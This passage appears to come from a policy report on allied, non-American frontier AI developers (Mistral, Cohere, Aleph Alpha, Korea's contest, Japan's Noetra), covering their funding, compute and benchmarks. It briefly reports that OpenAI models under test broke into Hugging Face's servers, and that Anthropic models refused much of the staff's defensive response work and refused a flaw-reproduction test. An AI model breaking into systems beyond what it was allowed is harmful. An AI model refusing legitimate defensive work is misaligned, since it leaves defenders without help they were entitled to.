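The Pentagon's experience therefore supports having several suppliers, but it is weak evidence that each ally needs several of its own. If an ally's only non-American provider failed, refused to allow a use or fell out with the ally's government, an American company could replace it unless Washington was cutting off supply at the same time.

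### What it costs to run several models

The most visible drawback of an extra supplier is the time it takes. Clearing Anthropic to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then ran security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before anyone could use it in operations. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. A second supplier needs the same checks, and staff must learn which model to trust with which task.

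The amount of testing grows with each provider and each release. Suppose an armed force uses AI in 50 applications and each provider releases four models a year. Testing every release in every application would take 200 rounds of tests a year with one provider and 600 with three. The force could instead test every release from one main provider and update a single backup once a year. That would take 250 rounds, a quarter more than relying on one provider, but the backup could be up to a year out of date.

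For much military work, an older backup model would be enough. Armed forces translate documents, summarise reports and track spare parts, and a model some way behind the frontier can help with all of these. A small drone that has lost its radio link needs a model compact enough to run on board, which rules out the largest ones. A military could therefore pay several frontier suppliers only for a few tasks, such as cyber defence, and use open-weight models for the rest.

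These costs are also small compared with the cost of creating a provider. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while a single leading training run in 2028 is projected to cost $6.6 billion. The Pentagon could add suppliers fairly cheaply because they already existed, and investors and commercial customers paid most of their bills. To get a second domestic supplier at the frontier, a French ministry would first have to help pay to create one, and military orders on the American scale would not come close to covering the cost.

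Competition among suppliers has another drawback for those who think the Pentagon should accept limits on how it uses AI. A company with no rivals could insist on its restrictions because the military would have no other supplier. Anthropic had rivals, and it told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect, a risk other companies will have noticed. Having several suppliers makes a military harder to cut off, but it also makes it harder for any one company to refuse a use on principle. Countries that want both secure supply and firm limits on military AI would have to put the limits into law, so that they bind the military and every supplier.

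## Mistral: a private European developer

Mistral, the Paris company that supplies the French armed forces, is the best-known private company in the democratic bloc trying to become a frontier provider. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Three years later it had about 1,000 employees. Its newest model, Large 4, cost little to train compared with the leading models, but it is probably close to a year behind them on broad tests. Catching up would take far more money than Mistral now receives from its customers.

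### Funding and revenue

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral. The co-leads were PSG Equity, an American investment firm, and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Mistral called the round the largest equity raise ever by a privately owned European technology firm, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Anthropic's valuation was still nearly 40 times as high.

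The five funding rounds that Orrick lists total about €5.8 billion ($6.7 billion). All the money shareholders have put into Mistral since 2023 would therefore cover only one leading training run at the $6.6 billion projected for 2028, leaving almost nothing for salaries, experiments or serving users.

Mistral's annual recurring revenue, roughly the current month's contract income multiplied by twelve, rose from $20 million in early 2025 to over $400 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). In September its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that annual recurring revenue was on track to reach $1 billion by the end of the year. If it reaches that level only in December, Mistral's revenue for the whole year will be well below $1 billion, and the company will probably miss the €1 billion revenue target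 for 2026 reported by VentureBeat (2026).

### Chips and data centres

Mistral used to rent its computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. If the loan covered the full price of the chips and nothing else, they cost about $60,000 each. Techzine puts the site's capacity at 44 megawatts.

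A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much standard training arithmetic per second as an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 35,000 H100s. This is about 0.2% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total. The share is small, but a single developer controls it, which is unusual in the EU.

Mistral's data-centre programme has a total budget of €4 billion and targets of 200 MW by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) by 2030. The company has announced a 10 MW centre for inference at Les Ulis, near Paris, and is developing a site at Borlänge in Sweden that will use Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. CNBC's *Europe's answer to OpenAI announces billion-dollar AI infrastructure push in Sweden* puts the Swedish investment at €1.2 billion.

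Mistral's loan for Bruyères-le-Châtel came to about $19 million per megawatt. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, the €4 billion budget would equip about 250 MW, enough for the 2027 target. A full gigawatt would cost about $19 billion, or four-fifths of the company's value, and the buildings and power connections might cost extra.

The world's AI computing power doubles every nine months, so Mistral's must double as quickly to keep its share. Mistral's electricity use would grow at that pace from about 50 MW in mid-2026 to 200 MW at the end of 2027, then slow to doubling every 15 or 16 months to reach 1 GW at the end of 2030. Its computing power would grow faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt, but its plans look closer to holding its share than to catching up.

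According to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to fund part of the expansion by spending billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Microsoft was already a shareholder and took no new stake. It will use some of the capacity for its own cloud and AI services and sell Mistral's models alongside its other products. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that the new capacity would include thousands of Vera Rubin chips. Mensch declined to give the exact terms.

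A large customer that commits in advance makes a data centre easier to finance, but Mistral cannot train its own models on chips while Microsoft is using them.

Mistral is also asking European companies for long-term commitments. In return, its "European Compute Units", introduced in August, give customers access to its infrastructure over several years, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The heads of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and CMA CGM, a French shipping group, endorsed the scheme.

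### What it took to train Large 4

Large 4 has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 49 billion of them at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of its network is divided into separate parts called experts. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the model selects 4 of its 128 experts and also uses one that is always active, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). This design lets a model store a lot of knowledge while keeping the computation per token low.

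Mistral trained it over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral gives the number of chips as 3,800, so 4,000 is probably a rounded figure. Using it and counting two months as 60 days:

4,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 5.76 million chip-hours.

Assuming one of these chips rents for $3 to $5 an hour, the run would have cost $17 million to $29 million. Mistral owns its chips, so it probably paid less. A $60,000 chip used constantly for four years costs about $1.70 an hour. The training cluster drew 10 megawatts, or about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, which adds about 26 cents an hour if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At these rates, the run would have cost about $11 million, excluding the building and interest.

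Even the top of the rental range is 6% of the $480 million that Abecassis and colleagues gave as the cost of the leading run of 2025. None of these figures includes staff, data, failed runs or the experiments before a final run, which can cost more than the run itself.

The number of computing operations is less certain, because it depends on how efficiently the chips worked. A Grace Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Suppose Mistral got 35% of that speed in practice:

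5.76 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

If Mistral used 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips can run twice as fast as 16-bit, the total could be near 4 × 10^25. If it managed only 20% of the 16-bit speed, the total would be about 10^25.

The model's size gives a way to check this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so 1.8 × 10^25 operations would be enough for about 60 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so the true compute figure for Large 4 may be towards the lower end of the range, unless Mistral repeated data or spent much of the two months on other kinds of training.

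Any figure in this range leaves Large 4 below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues used, so Mistral would still fail their test. The training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is among the largest with a public estimate. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 25 times the central estimate for Large 4. The leading companies rarely disclose their computing use, and their 2026 runs may well be larger.

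Mistral could do a much bigger training run with hardware it has already bought. Running all 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel for six months would supply about 60 million chip-hours, ten times as many as Large 4 needed. The run would exceed 10^26 operations and reach more than a third of Grok 4's total. But Mistral would have to stop using those chips for customers and other research, and its 2027 model would still have used less training compute than Grok 4 did in 2025.

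### How good Large 4 is

Mistral released a preview on 6 October and the downloadable weights on 29 October. In between, it trained the model for three more weeks using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results.

The broadest independent measure is the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The preview scored 38 on the version then in use, ranking 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. The preview's score fell to 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points each, while Anthropic's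 Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. This fits the earlier evidence that open models do worse on secret questions, although the new tests may simply be harder in areas where those models are weak.

The finished version of Large 4 scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. This is a big advance on Mistral's previous best model, which scores 5. Large 4 is strongest at office-type knowledge work (40.6) and weakest at science (13.0), by Raschka's (2026) calculations.

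The table puts this result beside others that Mistral and Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral supplied most of the coding and cybersecurity figures, though other organisations designed the tests.

| Test | Large 4 | Best other open model listed | Leading closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 (general ability) | 26 | about 32 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
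| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding tasks) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code quality) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | not listed |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing flaws) | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | not listed |

The figure of 32 is an inference from Le Fil IA, which reports a 26-point gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights.

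Mistral's claim to have the best open model for coding is plausible but rests on margins of a point or less over Chinese rivals. Its model is well behind the best closed models. In a blind comparison that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78%.

The extra training also helped less than the coding results suggest. It raised the Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, but the overall index by only one point. Its other clear benefit was cutting the average cost of a task from $4.21 to $2.06. The preview had cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan, so Large 4 is probably still expensive for an open model.

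Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, also told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open model for cybersecurity. Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index does not support this, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro both score higher. The preview did get the highest score of any model, 82%, on one test in the index, in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused, so Maier thinks the result partly measures willingness to do the task rather than skill.

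A model's willingness to do the work can still matter to a buyer. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The episode supports Mistral's argument that defenders need a model they control, but it also shows that a Chinese open model can fill that role for buyers who trust one.

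*How far behind are open models?* found that the best open models lag by eight to ten months on secret questions, which allows a rough estimate for Large 4. On the new Intelligence Index, the best open models are 26 points behind the leader and Large 4 is 32 points behind. If the lag in months grows in proportion to the gap in points, Large 4 is ten to twelve months behind. On public coding tests, Large 4 matches the best open models, so the study's figure of four to six months is a better guide there. Both estimates are crude, because progress on an index is rarely that steady.

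The lag also grows between releases. Mistral released its previous flagship, Large 3, in December 2025, ten months before Large 4. If the next flagship takes as long, a customer who relies on Large 4 could be more than a year and a half behind the frontier just before the new model arrives. Mistral could shorten the lag with frequent smaller updates, as it did in October.

### Whether customers can pay for a rising frontier

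Many customers seem to want protection from a cut-off. Stock said "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. But it is unclear how much of Mistral's revenue depends on that concern. Bergqvist said growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America, and an American company has little reason to seek a non-American supplier for such protection. It may instead want lower costs, control of its data or help adapting a model. Mistral also sells computing capacity, and that income may have little to do with demand for its models.

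The cost of the leading training run is growing about 2.4-fold a year, based on Abecassis and colleagues' figures for 2025 and 2028. If Mistral's annual revenue grew at the same rate from $1 billion at the end of 2026, it would reach about $5.7 billion at the end of 2028, still less than the $6.6 billion cost of a single leading run.

However, a company cannot spend all its revenue on one training run. If Mistral could spend a quarter of its revenue on the run, it would need about $26 billion a year. It had more than 125 customers in September, so $1 billion in revenue would average no more than $8 million per customer. At that rate, Mistral would need about 3,300 customers to bring in $26 billion.

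Investors could cover the difference for a time, as they do for the American companies. But they would have to believe that Mistral could eventually earn the money back, and a company selling the second-best product to a smaller market is a riskier investment. The September round shows that investors will fund Mistral at its present scale, but not that they would put in ten times as much.

Staying a year behind the frontier looks much more affordable. Even at the highest rental price assumed above, Large 4's final training run cost less than 3% of the annualized revenue Mistral expects to reach in December. A run ten times as large, at the same price per chip-hour, would cost up to $290 million. Mistral might fund that from revenue and new equity if research costs did not rise as quickly. So customers could plausibly sustain a near-frontier developer, although the gap might widen if the leaders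 keep increasing their spending.

Mistral earns nothing from much of the security it provides. Anyone can download Large 4 for free, so a ministry can keep a copy for emergencies without paying. Countries and companies that never use it also benefit if its existence makes Washington less likely to cut off supply or makes American companies offer better terms. Economists call this a positive externality, and it is the usual argument for public money. Mistral does protect some of its income through the licence. Maier reports that users may run and modify the model commercially, but a company offering it as a service to others needs a separate licence.

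Chinese open models also limit what Mistral can charge. Since August, Mistral has supported one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its platform. This is sensible for a company that sells computing and support, and it lets European customers use a Chinese model on European servers. But if customers are content with this, they have less reason to pay for training a European model.

### How independent Mistral is

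An American order like the one in June would not directly stop Mistral's service, because the company is based in France and has data centres in Europe. Mistral says it will run one European deployment of Large 4 end to end, under European law and independently of other digital service providers. Customers do not have that protection if they choose Mistral's option to run models in the United States, or if they reach its models through Microsoft, an American company.

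Mistral has a mix of owners, but no outside investor appears to control it. ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, which would have given it about 11%. In May VentureBeat described ASML as the largest shareholder. In the September round, Samsung and the other investors paid €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, which would have given them only about a seventh of the company in total.

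Samsung's investment is arguably a strength for the bloc as a whole, because a South Korean company and an EU-backed fund now share the cost of a French developer, a modest form of pooling without a treaty. The investment does not give South Korea's government a right to the models, and Samsung could sell its shares. Mistral may also list on the stock market, though Bergqvist said in September that it was not in talks to do so.

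Some of Mistral's other partners come from outside the allied democracies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, plans to build a 1.4 GW AI campus near Paris with Mistral, Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral has also announced a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, and will explore using its data centres. These deals bring in capital and customers, which Europe has not supplied enough of, but they could also give Gulf governments some influence over how Mistral grows.

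Mistral's dependence on Nvidia is the hardest to escape, because Nvidia supplies its chips, owns shares in it and is a partner in the planned campus. Mistral also depends on Microsoft as a shareholder, distributor and large customer for computing capacity. In a serious dispute, Washington could block new chips and perhaps make it difficult for Microsoft to keep paying. Mistral's expansion in Sweden would then stall, delaying the computing power for a larger successor to Large 4.

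Mistral's existing models would keep running. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), a compressed version of Large 4 needs only four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. A hospital group or ministry could therefore run a copy on about $240,000 worth of chips. Buyers without their own hardware would have to share Mistral's. At four chips per copy, the 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel could run 3,450 copies at once if Mistral used them for nothing else. Each copy can serve many users, but that is still little capacity for a continent that had just lost its American models.

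## National developers in Canada, Germany, South Korea and Japan

Mistral has grown mainly on private investment and sales, but other allied developers have relied more on government support. Canada and Germany backed a merger, South Korea made several teams compete, and Japan gave public money to one new company with dozens of corporate owners. Japan's public commitment is the largest of these, at up to $6.2 billion over five years, which is slightly less than the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2028.

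### A merger: Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. One of them, its chief executive Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Cohere sells to businesses and governments, which can run its Command models on their own computers. The company has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026).

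Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, was once Germany's hope for a rival to OpenAI. By April 2026 it had abandoned large language models in favour of specialised business applications, as Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters. It had also parted with its founder, Jonas Andrulis, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Its merger with Cohere therefore removed a company from the market but took away very little capacity to train frontier models.

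Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha in a deal announced on 24 April 2026, though the two companies present it as a merger. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Cohere's shareholders would own 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's would own 10%. Press reports valued the combined company at about $20 billion, nearly three times Cohere's valuation in September 2025. On those figures, Aleph Alpha's owners would get shares worth about $2 billion for a business that took in less than €1 million in 2023.

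Cohere was probably paying more for access to customers than for technology. Gomez cited Aleph Alpha's experience with small models and European languages, and its access to European authorities, according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*. The deal also brought in Schwarz Group, a major Aleph Alpha shareholder that owns the retailers Lidl and Kaufland. Schwarz promised €500 million (about $600 million), which Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls "structured financing", a term that can cover loans as well as shares. According to the heise article, it is doubtful that the deal would have happened without the group.

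Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement to combine on 16 September. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have more than 1,000 employees, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha's Ilhan Scheer will become chief operating officer, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). The deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year.

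The two governments laid the groundwork for the merger in February, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Germany's government has backed the merger politically, while the German money comes from Schwarz. Canada has gone further by giving Cohere government contracts ("We take care of our champions," the Canadian digital minister said) and becoming a shareholder in October.

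That investment was part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion ($5 billion), which Cohere calls the largest private financing by a Canadian technology company (Dina, 2026, *'Frontier fatalism'*). Schwarz led the round, and Nvidia took part. Canada agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion. If the round reaches its target and Canada gets ordinary shares at the same price, it will own about 4.5% of the company. That stake would be too small to give Canada control, but Cohere made commitments in return for the investment. It plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030.

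$1.2 billion would buy about 20,000 chips at the $60,000 per chip implied by Mistral's bank loan, leaving nothing for buildings or power. Schwarz will supply more computing through its cloud business, StackIT, and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). StackIT has other customers, so Cohere will presumably get only part of that capacity.

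The merged company's models have not yet reached the frontier, although Gomez calls it a champion "at the frontier". Cohere, like Mistral, fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Downing reports that Mistral's Large 4 was the highest-ranked model from outside the United States and China, which implies that Cohere's best model scored lower. Large 4 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 32 points on the newer Intelligence Index, so Cohere's best model probably trails by at least as much.

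Cohere's annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026, and its customer count rose twentyfold to 300. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) put Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million. If recurring revenue was already at that level in September 2025, it was about $640 million a year later. That is probably an upper limit, and it is still below the $1 billion that Mistral expects by December.

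### A contest: South Korea

South Korea launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. It aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million) and chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The science ministry drops the weakest team at each evaluation.

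The rules required teams to build their models independently. In January 2026, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of adapting a model from the Chinese company now called Z.ai. He had found that some parameters in the two models had a high cosine similarity, meaning that the two lists of numbers follow nearly the same pattern. But these parameters, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size, usually start at the same value and stay positive, so unrelated models can also score high on this measure. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and its accuser apologised.

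Naver Cloud's model used trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers a language model can process. Naver argued that reusing a standard component was sensible engineering and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry decided that teams could copy a published design but had to train the weights themselves. It eliminated Naver Cloud for failing this requirement and NC AI for a low score.

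The ministry's rule does little for security of supply, because Alibaba cannot withdraw weights that Naver has already copied. The rule is more useful as a test of skill, since a team that has never trained its own encoder may be unable to replace a borrowed one if it has a flaw or the supplier stops publishing new versions.

The ministry filled the vacancy with another start-up, Motif Technologies. The four remaining teams then submitted new models. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) lists the models, and *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their Intelligence Index scores.

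| Team | Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry eliminated the team with the best Intelligence Index score, and the weighting helps explain why. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Only 25 of the benchmark points came from the Intelligence Index, and the other 15 came from a Korean state agency's tests, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four points. The best and worst teams were five points apart on users' opinions and 2.4 apart on expert assessments, so Motif could have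 lost four points in those categories. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application.

Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria, but in October the same three teams were still in the contest. There had also been complaints that models were tuned to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

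Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October, 11 points more than Motif 3 and 21 to 27 points more than the three surviving models. Upstage's 37 is close to the 38 that the preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored that month. If the index did not change much between August and October, Upstage, like Mistral, is probably close to a year behind the frontier.

Motif 3's position is harder to judge. In August the ministry called it the best model from outside the United States and China, with a higher score than the Large 4 preview later got. Yet Downing later ranked Large 4 as the best such model. Motif 3 may have fallen sharply on the newer index, as other open models did, or the later ranking may have left it out.

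The winners receive mainly computing power rather than cash. Support rises from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second, and these figures are almost certainly per team. The ministry values the support at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, based on six months' rental. That is about $7 per chip-hour if each team gets 1,000 chips, which is expensive but plausible, compared with over $20 if all three teams share them.

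A thousand chips running for six months supply 4.4 million chip-hours, about three-quarters of what Mistral used for Large 4. At the 35% efficiency assumed for Mistral, and with each B200 performing about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, a team that used them for nothing else could reach:

4.38 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is about a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4. Teams led by large companies can add their own chips, but the public support alone is far too small for a frontier model.

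The government has come to a similar view. In October it confirmed that the contest would continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but it also plans a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme starting in March. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the contest is meant to spread AI through industry and public services, while the new programme will deal with cybersecurity threats and problems nobody could solve before. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), officials acknowledge that the situation changed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how fast capabilities were advancing.

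Two Korean academics quoted in the same article doubt that the two programmes can keep separate roles. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little reason to maintain the others. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the contest was originally meant to produce a frontier model, and warns against paying twice for the same datasets. Both objections are reasonable, but a frontier programme starting in March 2027 would be much riskier without experienced teams to recruit from, and the contest has at least produced several.

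### One company: Japan's Noetra

On 30 June 2026, Japan's economy ministry chose a group led by SoftBank to develop a domestic model, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The developer is a new company, Noetra, with 44 corporate backers, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. It can receive up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) in fiscal 2026. The rest depends on progress, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026). This condition puts some pressure on Noetra, but the ministry will have no second team in the programme to switch to if Noetra disappoints.

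Press reports in December 2025 had named Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, as SoftBank's main partner in the planned venture. They said the venture aimed to build a model with one trillion parameters, the same size as Large 4. Preferred Networks also makes its own AI models and chips. In August 2026 it signed a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a large defence contractor, according to its *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). Sakana AI, another Tokyo developer, was founded by former Google researchers. Japan therefore still has other developers, although it is concentrating its largest subsidy on one company.

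Noetra began full-scale research in July. It plans to publish a language model in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and then extend it to images and speech. By 2030 it aims to build a system that can understand and predict what happens in the physical world well enough to guide robots, factories and vehicles. It had no model available to test at launch, so its distance from the frontier is unknown.

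Noetra will build a general model aimed at manufacturing, where Japanese companies have decades of data from their own production lines, rather than try to match the American companies in every area. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, explains that Noetra chose this focus because American and Chinese spending has made the most advanced models, such as those for cyber defence, increasingly hard for Japan to catch. The plan fits the view of Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Goldman cites, that middle powers must find a niche to share in AI-driven growth. However, a model for factories may not replace the cyber-defence tools that allies lost in June.

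Japan's hardware plan is much larger than Korea's present support. The state will buy about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips for a site at Sakai, near Osaka, which is due to open in 2028. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the same figure. Mistral has half as many chips, of an older generation, at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Even if Rubin chips were no faster than Mistral's and ran at the same 35% efficiency, the Sakai site could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks and match Grok 4's training compute in about eight months.

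The timing weakens this advantage. World capacity is doubling every nine months, so a site that opens in mid-2028 will account for about a quarter of the share of that capacity it would have had at the end of 2026. Noetra will also have to train its first models on other machines.

### What other allies can buy

A supplier that serves only its home country adds little to the bloc's choice of providers. Cohere comes closest to being an alternative for other allies. Its customers include Canadian banks and Fujitsu in Japan, and it has offices in London, Paris and Seoul. Its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) that the company would work with European infrastructure and respect European sovereignty requirements.

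Cohere is still partly within American reach. Its announcement of the Aleph Alpha deal listed San Francisco as a headquarters alongside Toronto and Germany. An order like the one in June could therefore disrupt whatever Cohere develops or runs in California. The company could reduce this risk by keeping its model weights and essential engineers in Canada and Germany.

Foreigners can use the first-round models from Korea's contest because the teams released the weights. But the judges mainly valued usefulness within Korea. The ministry praised SK Telecom's model for its Korean, and Upstage for its integration with the Korean web portal Daum. An Australian ministry looking for a backup supplier would care little about either. It might well have preferred Motif 3, and could still buy from Motif if the company survives without the public chips.

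Of these developers, Noetra has the plans most focused on its home market. It intends to offer its models widely to Japanese companies, within the rules of Japan's foreign exchange and trade law, which also controls exports of sensitive technology. Its president nevertheless talks of giving the world a "third option" beside American and Chinese systems, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Foreign customers would need terms that guarantee continued access, or they would depend on Japan instead of the United States.

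The focus on domestic users follows from what each government wants to protect. Gordon (2026) observes in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* that Europe's chief concern is control of data, while much of Asia hopes to build a local industry. A programme can create jobs and better robots without giving any other ally a supplier. Allies that want the right to use one another's models in an emergency will have to negotiate it, preferably while governments are still handing out public money and developers have reason to agree.

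### Scale or several providers

Combining three equal budgets triples what a developer can spend on one model, enough to offset about 15 months of growth in the cost of the leading training run. After this one-time gain, the merged developer must increase its budget as fast as its rivals do, and it may have no potential merger partners left.

Consolidation would achieve little in South Korea because the country's teams have so few public chips between them. If the three remaining teams pooled those chips for six months, they could perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the central estimate for Large 4 but still well short of 10^26. The planned frontier programme would make a much bigger difference. Spending half of its $3.5 billion on chips at the price Mistral paid would buy about 29,000, nearly ten times as many as the three teams now receive.

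Skilled staff are harder to pool than chips. Three separate teams each need their own specialists in data, training and evaluation, and each may repeat experiments that another has already found useless. A merger can end this duplication, but it can also drive away researchers who dislike the new management. Cohere has given Aleph Alpha's Weinbach the top research post, which may help keep the Heidelberg staff.

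Budget calculations miss one advantage of competition, which is that nobody knows in advance which team will do best. Motif was not among Korea's original five, yet it produced the model with the highest index score. A government that had picked one champion in 2025 would almost certainly have picked another team. This is a reason to support several teams while training runs are cheap and fewer once they become expensive, roughly as Korea is doing. The approach works only if the judges select for the ability the next stage needs. By eliminating Motif, the ministry may have lost the team best suited to its frontier programme.

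Consolidation within one country costs the rest of the bloc little security. One order from Seoul could already stop all three Korean providers.

A merger across borders is a different matter. With the invented probabilities used earlier (2% a year for a company failing, 4% for a government ordering a cut-off), a buyer with one Canadian and one German supplier would lose both in about 0.35% of years. If the two companies merged and either government could stop the whole business, the buyer would lose its service far more often:

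1 − (0.98 × 0.96²) ≈ 0.097, or 9.7%.

That is worse than the 5.9% for a company under a single government. But if each government could stop only the operations on its own territory, and the other office had the weights, staff and chips to carry on, the risk would fall to about 2.2%. Most of the remaining risk would be that the company itself fails.

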